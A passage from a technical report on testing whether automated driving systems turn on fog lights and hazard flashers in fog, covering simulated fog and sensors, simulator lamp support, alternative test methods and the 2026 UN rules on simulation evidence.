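| 100 | 0.030 | Chinese expressways: hazard flashers become compulsory too. Britain: headlights become compulsory and fog lights legal |
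| 50 | 0.060 | Germany: rear fog lights become legal |

Panwar and colleagues produced fog with α at 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 to train and test object detectors. The values suit that purpose, but the last two fall almost exactly on legal thresholds. A tester checking a lamp rule should choose values clearly above and below the threshold, because rounding could otherwise change the verdict.

Simulators don't necessarily let a tester set α. CARLA has separate settings for the density of the fog, the distance at which it begins and how quickly it thins with height, and none of them is a visibility. A tester can measure α instead:

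1. Place a dark panel against a bright background at a known distance from the ego vehicle's camera.
2. Take one picture in clear air and one in fog, using pixel values proportional to brightness.
3. Divide the panel's contrast in fog by its contrast in clear air. If a panel 40 metres away keeps 30% of its contrast, α is −ln(0.3) / 40, or 0.03, and visibility is 100 metres.
4. Repeat at several distances. If α changes with distance, the fog doesn't follow the formula and no single visibility describes it.

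### Whether the sensors respond to fog

Fog affects each kind of sensor differently. In a camera image, it weakens the light from an object and adds a haze of its own. Panwar and colleagues calculate each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

where *J* is the pixel in clear air, *t* is the fraction of light that gets through, and *A* is the brightness of the haze.

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so fog reduces the returning light to exp(−2α*R*) of its strength in clear air, where *R* is the distance to the object. At the visibility distance, only 0.25% is left. Droplets also reflect some of the pulse, which can create false points near the car. Fog barely affects radar, because the waves of a 77 GHz car radar are about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets are at most about 0.04 millimetres across.

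Common simulators often apply fog only to the camera. According to *Beam Prediction Based on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), CARLA draws bad weather well, but its lidar only traces rays to solid surfaces, so particles in the air don't affect it. The researchers therefore added fog to the lidar data afterwards, as did Panwar and colleagues. In a forum post, *Fog and Volumetrics Do Not Affect LiDAR Sensor (RTX LiDAR)*, a user of NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim 4.2.0 reported that fog changed the camera images, but even the most extreme settings had no effect on the lidar. Rong and colleagues say that LGSVL simulates weather, but don't report whether it alters the lidar readings.

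A tester can check this during the on/off audit by parking the car, recording lidar data with the fog at zero and at its maximum, and comparing the two recordings. If they are the same, the simulator needs a fog model for lidar. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) describes one built into CARLA. False points appeared around the car at a visibility of 50 metres and became stronger at 20 metres. They were more common toward open space, where no nearby object returned a stronger signal.

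This gap can change whether a car passes a test. Panwar and colleagues' simulated lidar has a range of 120 metres in clear air, but in their densest fog it returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h that takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 40 metres to stop. With CARLA's standard lidar, it could detect an obstacle in time, but with the fog model it would hit the obstacle.

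Radar needs no such correction. Panwar and colleagues deliberately left theirs unchanged, because an invented fog effect would have made the data less realistic.

### Comparing simulated fog with real fog

Simulated fog is hard to compare directly with real fog because researchers can't produce real fog on demand for a road test. Panwar and colleagues note that real fog comes with changes in light and traffic, and that there is usually no matching recording of the same scene in clear air. They list several collections of real foggy images, but none has calibrated visibility, so a tester can't simply match simulated fog with 100 metres of visibility to real fog with the same visibility.

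One way to check whether simulated fog is realistic is to train a detector on it and test the detector in real fog. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) introduced a physical model that adds fog to lidar recordings made in clear weather. The researchers applied it to the training part of a dataset called Seeing Through Fog, then tested on recordings from the same dataset made in real fog. This test can show whether the simulated fog is realistic enough to be useful, which comparing pictures can't.

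Weaker checks are still in use. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) presents a tool that adds fog to camera and lidar data. One check of the tool used a single representative frame from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of real driving data. The fogged frame looked plausible because distant parts of the camera image faded, while the lidar data kept most nearby objects, lost distant ones and gained false points. But looking plausible doesn't show that an ADS would respond to the frame as it would to real fog.

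*FogDrive* shows why appearance is a poor guide to realism. Panwar and colleagues recorded 666 scenes in CARLA, each in clear air and in three densities of fog, and measured how well a camera-based detector found vehicles. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Visibility | Detector trained on clear images | Detector trained on fog of the same density |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.693 |
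| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 61% of its score in the densest fog, and training on foggy images recovered most of the loss. The researchers also tried removing the fog from the images before detection. In light fog, a modern neural network restored images much closer to the clear originals than a 2009 method (26.4 against 13.0 decibels on a standard measure of similarity), but the detector scored slightly higher with the older method (0.627 against 0.609). To judge whether simulated fog is realistic, a tester should therefore compare what the ADS detects in simulated and real images, as well as how similar the images look.

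All of these scores come from simulated fog, and Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result on real measurements before relying on it. A detector trained on a simulator's fog may have learned the peculiarities of that fog. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) argues that completely simulated data can "in no way" replace real recordings where safety is critical. That argument concerns training data for neural networks, but it also applies to an ADS that must recognise fog before turning on its lamps. Such an ADS needs a test on real foggy images, even if it passes every simulated drive.

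### What a simulated lamp has to do

Simulated lamps vary in realism. The simplest is just a switch that the ADS can operate and whose state the trace records. A more realistic lamp also glows in camera images but doesn't light up anything else. The most realistic lamp also illuminates the road, and the fog scatters its light.

| What the tester wants to know | What the lamp needs |
|---|---|
| Does the ADS turn on its fog lights and flashers in fog? | Logged state |
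| Does it signal before changing lanes? | Logged state |
| Does it avoid high beam when close behind another vehicle? | Logged state, plus the distance between the vehicles |
| Does it notice another vehicle's hazard flashers or turn signals? | Visible glow on the other vehicle |
| Does it detect a pedestrian in the beam of its own headlights? | Light that illuminates the scene |
| Does its own high beam dazzle its cameras in fog? | Light that scatters in fog |

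Testers can check most rules about using lamps from the logged state alone, even if the reason for the rule is how the light behaves. For example, British law restricts fog lights partly because they dazzle other drivers, but a tester can check compliance from the switch position and the visibility.

If an ADS drives at night using cameras, the simulator also needs to model its headlight beams. In the dark, the headlights determine what the ADS can detect, and therefore whether it has slowed down enough for the poor visibility. If the simulator brightens the whole scene instead, the ADS may detect a pedestrian whom a real camera would miss.

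Adding fog to finished images doesn't reproduce the way fog scatters light from headlights, because the camera formula above has a term for general haze (*A*) but none for the car's own lamps. Fog added this way would dim a lamp with distance, but wouldn't produce the bright veil that headlights can cause in real fog. Half of the scenes in *FogDrive* take place at night, so this limitation matters to anyone using them to study lamps. To model the veil, the simulator has to calculate the light from each lamp and the fog together.

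A tester can check whether the simulator models light scattered by fog by parking the car in fog at night and taking pictures with the headlights off, on low beam and on high beam. If high beam adds no haze in front of the camera, the simulator isn't modelling this scattering.

### Running the same test in two simulators

Another way to test whether realism matters is to run the same scenario in a simple simulator and a detailed one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) did this in *SimFusion* with 592 scenarios and two systems. They ran Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, in CARLA and in a basic simulator that supplied the true positions of objects. They ran FrenetiX, a motion planner, in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in the two-dimensional CommonRoad. A scenario failed if, for example, the car came too close to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

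The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. These figures overstate the agreement, because nearly all of it came from scenarios that passed in both. Only 1.7% of the scenarios, about ten, failed in both. The simple simulator reproduced 11% to 25% of the failures found in the detailed one, depending on the system. It is unclear which kind of disagreement was more common, because the paper's text says the simple simulators mainly missed failures, but its published rates imply that they more often raised false alarms.

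Searching for failures in the simple simulator could waste time. In one scenario, where a slower vehicle cut in front of the car, six searches in the simple simulator averaged 612 tests each and found no failures that also occurred in CARLA. Searches run entirely in CARLA averaged 129 failures in 320 tests.

Sorokin and colleagues trained a model to predict when a simple simulator and a detailed one would agree, so that they could run only the doubtful scenarios in the detailed one. This method found about twice as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. But when they took a sample of tests that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed.

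These results add to the doubts about ground-truth input, because the simple simulator for Autoware Mini also bypassed the sensors. They don't show how often verdicts on traffic law would change. The failures depended on small distances and times, such as coming within a metre of a pedestrian, while a rule about a lamp switch may be much less sensitive to such small differences.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) starts from the idea that a result is more reliable if two simulators agree on it. That is reasonable when their errors are independent, but if both simulators let lidar pass through fog unhindered, both may give the same wrong result.

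Only a comparison with a real car can expose a shared error. Rong and colleagues describe such a comparison for LGSVL, using a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. With researchers from UC Berkeley, they ran thousands of scenarios in simulation and selected several to repeat at the site with a real car. They concluded that simulation was effective at identifying tests worth running on the track, which is a weaker claim than that simulated and real tests gave the same verdicts. They don't mention fog or lamps.

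### How often repeated runs disagree

The same test can also give different results in the same simulator. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that vehicles in CARLA took noticeably different paths even when the starting conditions were identical. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied how such variation affects automated testing.

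Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the problem by running each scenario ten times. Results differed between runs in 96 of 220 scenarios (43.6%) in CARLA and 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The two simulators ran different driving systems and scenarios, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the simulators themselves. The researchers also counted any change in the number of violations as a different result, even if the car failed every time, such as by running one red light in some runs and two in others.

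The variation depended strongly on the rule. Among CARLA's unstable scenarios, the number of stop-sign violations never changed and the number of red-light violations hardly did. Collisions with other vehicles and failures to keep up with traffic varied most, because they depend on exactly where other vehicles are, and a small difference at the start can grow during the drive. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs diverged within the first few exchanges between the simulator and the driving system. The fog-light rule should be fairly stable, since it depends on a constant fog setting and a switch rather than on where other vehicles are.

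Apollo's results also vary between runs. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 658 scenarios in which Apollo had collided and ran each one nine more times. In 471 of them (71.6%), the collision happened every time. The planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but small differences in timing change which messages it receives. In one scenario, Apollo cut in front of a waiting car and hit it in some runs, but avoided the crash in 16 of 20.

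A fault that appears in one run in five has about a 51% chance of not appearing in three runs and an 11% chance of not appearing in ten. LawBreaker's reruns would have removed many accidental failures, but Sun and colleagues don't report rerunning the tests that passed, so occasional violations could have been missed there.

Huai and colleagues offer a way to investigate an unstable failure. They record the messages that reach the planning module during a drive and replay them to that module alone. This reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases. The same method could help with lamps if a tester recorded the inputs to the control module, which handles lamps in Apollo.

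### Setting a tolerance from the rule

A simulator only needs to be accurate enough for the rule under test. *On Determinism of Game Engines* proposes deciding how much variation is acceptable and then finding the conditions in which the simulator stays within that limit. A tester can extend this idea to all errors by using the rule to decide how much error is acceptable. The following example, about stopping at a red light, uses invented numbers.

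1. **Find the margin.** This is how far the car is from breaking the rule, here the distance between the front of the car and the stop line.
2. **List what affects it.** For this rule, that includes the brakes, the road surface and how early the ADS detects the light.
3. **Measure the error and its direction.** Suppose that the simulated car stops up to 0.8 metres shorter than the real one, and never longer.
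4. **Repeat the test.** Suppose that ten runs show the stopping point varying by up to 0.4 metres either way.
5. **Set a tolerance for each verdict.** A pass needs a margin of more than 1.2 metres, because both errors could hide a violation. A fail needs the car to be more than 0.4 metres past the line. The braking error can't explain a fail, since the real car would have gone further.
6. **Record anything in between as undetermined.** A car that stops 1 metre before the line hasn't shown that it would obey the rule on a road.

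A test of the fog rule should set visibility far enough below the threshold to allow for measurement error. If the measured visibility could be wrong by 20%, a setting of 150 metres means a true visibility between 120 and 180 metres, so Article 81 certainly requires fog lights. A setting of 180 metres could mean anything from 144 to 216 metres, a range that crosses the threshold, so the tester should choose thicker fog.

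Low fidelity is harmless when no plausible error could change the test's verdict. For example, CARLA's lidar, which fog doesn't affect, may be good enough at low speed. At 40 km/h, the car in the earlier example needs about 21 metres to stop, so it could avoid the obstacle whether the lidar detected it at 120 metres or at 36. The same lidar is unacceptable at 60 km/h, so the tester has to judge fidelity separately for each rule and set of conditions.

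One of the two verdicts, pass or fail, may also remain valid when a feature is unrealistic. If the simulated lidar works too well in fog and the car still fails to stop for an obstacle, it would probably fail on a real road too. But the tester should first check how the ADS recognises fog. If it relies on the false points that fog creates in lidar data, and the simulator leaves them out, the car may not slow down as it would on a real road.

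## Testing the rule another way

When a set-up can't test the fog-light rule, a tester can often get part of the answer another way. The quickest is to read the ADS's commands, which may take a day, and the slowest is to drive a real car through fog, which can take months to arrange. A developer can also decide that the car won't drive in fog, but then has to test whether it stays out of fog.

### Checking the command

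The tester can replace the lamps' states in the formula with the ADS's commands:

always( fog ≥ 0.5 → (fogLightCommand and warningFlashCommand) )

If the test checks the commands the ADS sends, the simulated car needs no lamps. A pass shows that the ADS chose the right lamps and sent the commands, but not that any lamp would come on. The tester needs a small program that saves the ADS's messages, and should also run the scenario in clear weather to catch an ADS that always sends "on".

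Autoware recommends that a vehicle report its turn signals on */vehicle/status/turn_indicators_status* only when they change, although many vehicles report them continuously. A program that records lamp messages should therefore carry the last value forward between messages, or it may fill the gaps with "off".

This method doesn't work if the ADS has no field for the lamp. If LawBreaker's note about Apollo is right, the tester can report only that Apollo, as built, can't obey the rule.

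### Adding the lamp to the simulated car

A simulated fog-light switch is enough to test the fog rule. The bridge sets a variable, and the simulated car reports its value. Adding this is probably a few days' work if the tester can edit the simulator's code.

A home-made switch adds less evidence than it appears to because it copies the command. The switch and the command can differ only if a message is late or lost, and the real car's wiring, control unit and bulb remain untested. The main benefit is that existing tools can work on the rule again. For example, REDriver's correction could take effect, and FixDrive would no longer discard instructions that correctly call for fog lights.

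Adding a lamp that also appears in camera images takes more work. BeamNG's *Smooth lighting emissive materials and light props* lists what a modeller has to connect: the car's electrical functions, a map of the parts that glow, the glowing materials and the light sources.

### Changing simulator

Another simulator may already have fog lights, but switching requires new maps, scenarios and bridges, which can take weeks. The new simulator also may not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues moved to Apollo Studio, the fog-light command still had no effect. The table shows what the documentation lists for the main alternatives, with LGSVL for comparison.

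| Simulator | Fog lights | Hazard flashers | Turn signals | Can an ADS command them? | Can a tester read them back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Yes, one setting for front and rear | No separate setting, but both turn signals together can stand in | Yes | Yes, if the bridge passes on the command | Yes |
| AWSIM with Autoware | None listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for flashers and turn signals | Yes, for flashers and turn signals |
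| BeamNG.tech | Yes, on cars that have them | Yes | Yes | Through its Python interface | Yes |
| esmini | Yes, front and rear | Yes | Yes | Not directly, since the scenario file sets them | Yes, in its data output |
| LGSVL, kept running with SORA SVL | A status value, perhaps with no lamp behind it | Unclear | Yes | Unclear for Apollo | Yes, through the bridge |

SORA SVL replaces only LG's cloud service, so it doesn't change the simulator's lamps. AWSIM, which also runs on the Unity game engine, is the closest thing to a successor for Autoware users. Its *ROS2 topic & service list* includes a command and a status report for both the hazard flashers and the turn signals, so a tester can probably check the part of the fog rule that covers hazard flashers without adding a lamp. The list has no entry for fog lights, headlights or weather, so the tester has to find another way to set and record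 the fog.

Users can extend AWSIM. In *Development of a High-Fidelity Simulation of Silesia Ring with ROS 2 Integration*, Krecht (2026) built a racing circuit and a race car with the same sensors as the real car. Adding a fog-light switch should take less work.

An Autoware tester still has to confirm that the vehicle has hazard flashers. Autoware's instructions to developers are to treat the status of missing flashers as disabled, which is also the value for flashers that are off. Missing flashers therefore look the same as flashers that the ADS failed to turn on.

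CARLA has the opposite problem, because it can turn on the fog lights itself. Its traffic manager, the component that drives background vehicles, can also control their lamps automatically. The code in *VehicleLightStage.cpp* turns on a vehicle's position lamps, low beam and fog lights above a set fog density, and turns the fog lights off below it. It also turns off both turn signals unless the vehicle is about to turn.

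If a tester mistakenly puts the ego vehicle under the traffic manager and enables automatic lamps, the fog lights come on in thick fog whatever the ADS does. If the ADS turns on both turn signals as hazard flashers, the traffic manager turns them off. The vehicle passes the fog-light half of the rule and fails the flasher half, but neither result depends on what the ADS did. To check for this, the tester can run a foggy drive with the ADS disconnected. If a lamp comes on, the simulator is turning it on.

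In BeamNG.tech, a program can turn the turn signals and hazard lights on or off and set the fog lights to off, on or bright. BeamNG warns that a command to a lamp the car lacks has no effect and produces no error, so the tester should check the lamps' state with the simulator's Electrics sensor. BeamNG's *Electrics* lists two values for the hazard lights, one that goes on and off with each flash and one that stays at 1 while the hazard lights are on. A test of the fog rule should use the steady value, because the flashing one would make an "always" formula false within about a second.

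The simulator's bridge to ROS 1 can report the state of the lamps, but the driving command BeamNG documents for it has fields only for steering, throttle, brakes, clutch and gear. An ADS connected this way would need an extra program to pass its lamp commands to the Python interface.

The last alternative, esmini, is a lightweight program that plays scenario files. Its *Scenario features* describes lamps that glow without lighting their surroundings, and fog that a tester sets as a visual range in metres. The fog setting suits Article 81, whose thresholds are also in metres. But the scenario file turns the lamps on, so the tester would have to write code to connect the ADS's commands to the lamps.

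No simulator in the table supports testing the complete fog rule with Apollo. CARLA comes closest, since it has fog and fog lights and ROMAN's developers have already run Apollo 8.0 in it. The tester would still need to confirm that Apollo sends a lamp command and that the bridge passes it to CARLA.

### Lamps in scenario and data formats

Switching simulators is easier when scenarios and results use common formats. ASAM, an industry association for vehicle development standards, maintains two relevant formats. OpenSCENARIO describes the events in a scenario, and the Open Simulation Interface (OSI) defines the data that a simulator passes to other programs, including the true state of every vehicle.

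A scenario file can turn a vehicle's lamps on or off or make them flash. The lamp types in ASAM's *Enumeration VehicleLightType* include front and rear fog lights, hazard flashers and turn signals. ASAM (2026) added tail lights, which Article 58 also requires in fog, only in version 1.4, released in May. The list still has no entry for the outline lamps that the article mentions.

OpenSCENARIO has no standard condition for checking whether a lamp is on. ASAM's *Class EntityCondition* lists version 1.3's conditions on vehicles, which cover speed, distance and collisions, among others, but not lamps. ASAM's *Changes in version 1.4 compared to version 1.3* lists no new one for lamps. The test oracle therefore has to get the lamp's state from the simulator.

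A completed lamp action doesn't prove that the lamp came on. Under ASAM's *7.4 Actions*, an action on a vehicle counts as complete even if it ended because a prerequisite was missing. The prerequisite for a lamp action is that the lamp type exists, according to ASAM's *7.5 Actions at runtime*. A scenario that tries to turn on a missing fog light could therefore finish normally.

Testers can use lamp actions on other vehicles, or on the ego vehicle during an on/off audit. During the test itself, a lamp action on the ego vehicle would turn on the lamp that the ADS should control.

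The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) can express both halves of the fog rule. Its *LightState Struct Reference* has separate fields for front and rear fog lights and a value for hazard flashers. All the fields are optional, and a simulator must not use "unknown" in its record of the true state. A simulator without fog lights should therefore leave those fields out, and the test tool should treat an absent field as a missing lamp, not as "off".

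The format's simplifications can still affect a verdict:

- Turn signals and hazard flashers share one field, which can be left, right or hazard but not two of these at once. A trace can't show a car signalling left with its hazards on.
- esmini writes both low beam and daytime running lights to OSI's headlight field. A car with only its daytime running lights on could therefore pass a test of Article 58's headlight requirement.
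- OSI has a separate message for what a car's own systems report about the car. ASAM's *open_simulation_interface* (2022) describes parts of that message for the powertrain, brakes, steering, wheels and location, but none for lamps. The tester should log the ADS's lamp commands separately.

Tools implement these parts of the formats unevenly. esmini supports all the standard lamp types. openPASS, another open-source simulator, supports only turn signals and hazard flashers, according to its *Mapping of OpenSCENARIO Actions*. One tool hosted by the Eclipse Foundation did not write lamp states to OSI until a code change titled *Fill light state in OSI ground truth*.

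CARLA's scenario player, ScenarioRunner, follows OpenSCENARIO 1.0. CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support* lists no action for controlling lamps and no ready-made pass/fail check for them. A scenario file can directly set the weather only at the start, so it can't make fog appear during a drive. But it can run a separate script, which a tester could use to change the fog or switch another vehicle's lamps on or off.

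### Neural simulators

Some newer simulators use neural networks to produce camera images, either by reconstructing a scene from recordings of a real drive or by generating video from a description and the car's movements. Their usefulness for testing a traffic rule depends on whether they also keep a record of the scene, because an image may show glowing fog lights even though no variable records that they are on.

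In a reconstruction, other cars may keep their lamps on or off as recorded. If a car had its fog lights off, the tester needs a way to edit them. In generated video, a lamp may appear because the network has learned that cars in fog often have their lamps on, but it may vanish a few frames later.

The ego vehicle's own lamps are a harder case because its cameras rarely capture them. An ordinary vehicle model running alongside the network has to supply their state. A neural simulator therefore doesn't solve the problem of a missing fog light, however realistic its images are.

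A tester could use an image classifier to label the lamps of other cars, but one wrong label can change the result of an "always" rule. If the classifier is right in 95% of frames and its errors are independent, its chance of labelling all 100 frames in a sequence correctly is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. Combining the labels over a second or so would reduce the errors, and the tester should record any moments still in doubt as unknown.

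Neural simulators may be more useful for testing whether an ADS recognises fog, since that depends on realistic images. But a description such as "dense fog" doesn't specify visibility in metres, so the tester would have to measure it in the images. A combined set-up avoids some of these problems by using a conventional simulator to track the positions, weather and lamp states, and a neural network only to turn them into images. The tester then has to check that the images match the recorded states.

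### Real lamps and real fog

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator runs the drive while real parts of the car respond to the ADS's commands. For the fog rule, those parts are the lamps and the control unit that switches them, and a light sensor confirms that the lamps come on. This test can reveal faults that a simulated lamp leaves out. For instance, many cars allow the rear fog light only when the headlights or front fog lights are already on, so a correct command can fail to turn it on.

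Such a rig may take weeks or months to build, and it doesn't show whether the ADS would recognise real fog. It is worth building if the developer wants to repeat the test after every software update or see what happens when a bulb fails. For a single check, a tester can get much the same result in an afternoon by sending the command through a parked car's normal interface and filming the lamps.

Some test centres can produce artificial fog in a hall or over a stretch of track, so a tester can check the whole rule on a real car. A visibility meter shows whether visibility is above or below the legal threshold. But the fog covers a limited distance, and its droplets may differ from those in natural fog. A booking of several days might allow a few dozen runs, enough to find a common fault but probably not a rare one.

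Cars already on the road can provide more data. The tester logs the fog, the lamp commands and the lamps' reported states, and checks the rule afterwards. If there are no failures in *n* independent foggy drives, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 60 foggy drives without a failure, that limit is about 5%. If one drive in 50 is foggy, collecting 60 foggy drives takes about 3,000 drives in total.

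The record of the fog needs to come from a source other than the ADS under test. If the ADS fails to detect fog and the log relies on its output, the log will show clear air and the failure will be recorded as a vacuous pass. A nearby weather station or a later review of the camera images can provide an independent record. The log should also show who turned on the lamps, because a safety driver may have done it before the ADS could.

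The lamp's reported state needs checking too. The vehicle-data vocabulary that Eclipse Leda documents has a field for whether the front fog light is defective, but the value in its example is "NotAvailable" until someone sets it, so the field is useful only if the car fills it in.

Road monitoring is better suited to finding rare faults that earlier tests missed. It can't replace tests before release, because it finds a failure only after a car has driven through fog with its fog lights off.

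### Excluding fog from the ODD

An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its developer intends it to drive. If the ODD excludes fog, the ADS shouldn't start a drive in fog. Since fog can also form during a drive, the tester needs a rule for leaving it, such as:

always( fog ≥ 0.5 → eventually within 60 seconds (parked or humanDriving) )

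The 60 seconds are only an example. This rule needs no lamps, so a simulator without them can test it. The test may take only a few days, but the car can't operate in fog. That may be acceptable in a dry city but a problem on a foggy coast.

Even if the developer excludes fog, the ADS has to recognise it, and the fog-light rule in Article 58 still applies while the ADS looks for somewhere to stop. Stopping without lamps could be worse than continuing, because a stationary car in fog is easy to hit from behind. The developer therefore still has to test the lamps, but for a short manoeuvre rather than a whole journey.

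### The fog-light rule in five parts

For a car that will drive in fog, the tester can split the rule into parts and test each part in the easiest way that is good enough.

| Part | Cheapest adequate test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising fog | Replay recordings of real fog with known visibility through the ADS | The ADS detects fog below the legal threshold, and doesn't report it in clear air |
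| Deciding | Run a simulation that gives the ADS the degree of fog directly | The ADS chooses both sets of lamps in fog and leaves the fog lights off in clear air |
| Commanding | Save the ADS's messages during the same simulation | Both commands go out promptly and stay on |
| Lighting the lamp | Send the commands to a parked car and film it | Both sets of lamps come on and stay on |
| Being seen | Check the lamps' approval documents and how they sit on the car | The lamps have approval and nothing covers them |

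LGSVL is adequate for testing whether the ADS decides to turn on the fog lights and sends the command, since neither step requires a simulated lamp. This assumes that the ADS has a fog-light command and can accept the degree of fog as an input. Apollo may need changes for both, because its developers have to implement the decision before anyone can test it.

Testing whether the ADS recognizes fog is likely to take the most work, because simulated fog isn't enough and a tester may have to record real fog beside a visibility meter. If the ADS gets its fog information from a weather service, the test is simpler, but the tester has to check how quickly and how locally the service reports fog.

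The rule is meant to make the car visible, though Article 58 requires only that the lamps be on. In most markets, a lamp must pass a test of its brightness in several directions before it goes on sale. The tester can rely on that result unless the developer has changed the car, for example by mounting a sensor in front of a lamp.

### Faults between the parts

A car can pass all five tests and still break the rule. Suppose each part works in 95% of foggy drives. If the failures are independent, the whole chain works in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of them. If no two parts fail in the same drive, the figure is 75%. Even these figures assume that each part is tested under the same conditions it would meet in the complete car.

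That assumption can easily fail. The recognition module might report visibility in metres, while the tester gave the decision module a number from 0 to 1. If the conversion between them is wrong, the lamps may come on at 100 metres instead of 200, even though both modules passed their tests.

Delays also add up. If recognising the fog, deciding to use the lamps and switching them on take five seconds each, every part meets a five-second limit, but the lamps come on after 15 seconds. By then, a car travelling at 60 km/h has gone 250 metres into the fog. The lamps can affect recognition too, because the fog scatters their light back and changes the camera image. An ADS that then misjudges the fog might switch its lamps off and on repeatedly.

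Obeying one traffic rule can interfere with obeying another. According to Autoware, hazard lights may have priority over turn signals, so a car could pass a separate test of each rule and still fail to signal a turn in fog. Lights can also affect driving functions. BeamNG.tech includes a lane-keeping assistant that slows the car for corners as well. BeamNG states that the assistant works only when the hazard lights and turn signals are off, so a car with such an assistant would lose it by obeying Article 58.

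A few runs with the complete car in artificial fog can reveal faults of this kind. The tester starts the car in clear air, lets it drive into the fog and films the lamps from the roadside. Since the separate tests covered a wide range of conditions, the tester can focus these runs on visibility near the threshold, turns in fog, and fog that comes and goes.

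## Meeting regulators' conditions for simulation evidence

In Europe and many other places, a new type of car can go on sale only after an approval authority accepts the developer's safety evidence. If some of that evidence comes from a simulator, the developer also has to show that the simulation is good enough for how its results are used. New rules are making this process, called credibility assessment, a legal duty in more countries. The simulator's lack of fog lights is a fair test of these rules, because an assessment that doesn't reveal such an obvious gap is unlikely to reveal subtler ones.

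### The rules and their dates

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADSs), UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they are the first global rules for fully autonomous driving and have the support of major car markets, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States.

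The two texts cover mostly the same topics but belong to different treaties. Countries that apply R185 recognise one another's approvals, while GTR 26 takes effect only through national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each country in GTR 26's treaty should start putting some or all of the text into its own rules or explain in writing why it can't.

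R185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the treaty object. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified them that they had six months to do so. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the legal procedure for R185 takes longer.

Official guidance on interpreting both texts will probably arrive after that. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle regulation, gives March 2027 as its planned adoption date, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

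The EU has had its own regulation since 2022, and China is introducing two mandatory standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has also published a voluntary method for judging simulators.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| R185 | Due to take effect around 30 January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | Established in June 2026, but binding only where a country puts it into national law |
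| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with a current version dated 24 March 2026 |
| China's driver-assistance standard | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China's automated-driving standard | Approval draft released in June 2026, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027 |
| ISO/PAS 34506:2026 | Available for voluntary use since autumn 2026 |

NHTSA's guidance on ADSs is voluntary, and the agency is revising it. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters for the revision on obeying the laws of different jurisdictions and on advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so any new American advice on simulation will not come soon.

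### What the UN rules ask for

Both texts require an ADS to obey traffic law. UN News includes signalling in the driving task and reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-road trials. In a country that requires fog lights in fog, a car that leaves them off would therefore break traffic law and fail to meet the regulation.

However, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the draft texts depended more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence. The approval authority reviews the safety case under R185, and a designated assessor reviews it under GTR 26, according to Inside Global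 Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

This gives the developer considerable freedom over what to claim and how to support it. A developer could claim in a safety case that a car obeys traffic law in fog and cite 10,000 simulated drives, none with a working fog light. Unless the developer disclosed this gap, the assessor would find it only by comparing the claim with what the simulator can do.

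*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by London, lists the conditions in the draft of GTR 26, including a fairly demanding duty to disclose. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators, and so has an interest in strict rules. The draft required manufacturers to state what their simulation tools are suitable for and to describe the tools' limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Manufacturers also had to estimate errors numerically and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of fidelity, but required quality in proportion to the risk.

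An on/off audit reveals a missing lamp that the developer might not otherwise know about, and the developer can then easily list it as a limitation. Sun and colleagues explained the missing fog lights differently in two papers, and an assessor who received both as evidence would have good reason to ask which explanation was right.

R185 also has rules on coverage, meaning how completely the tests represent what the car has to handle. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes them by paragraph. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it may have a commercial interest in emphasizing these rules. According to Foretellix, the developer must set coverage targets for the ODD and explain how the chosen scenarios meet them. Insufficient coverage of foreseeable conditions is a reason to reject the safety case.

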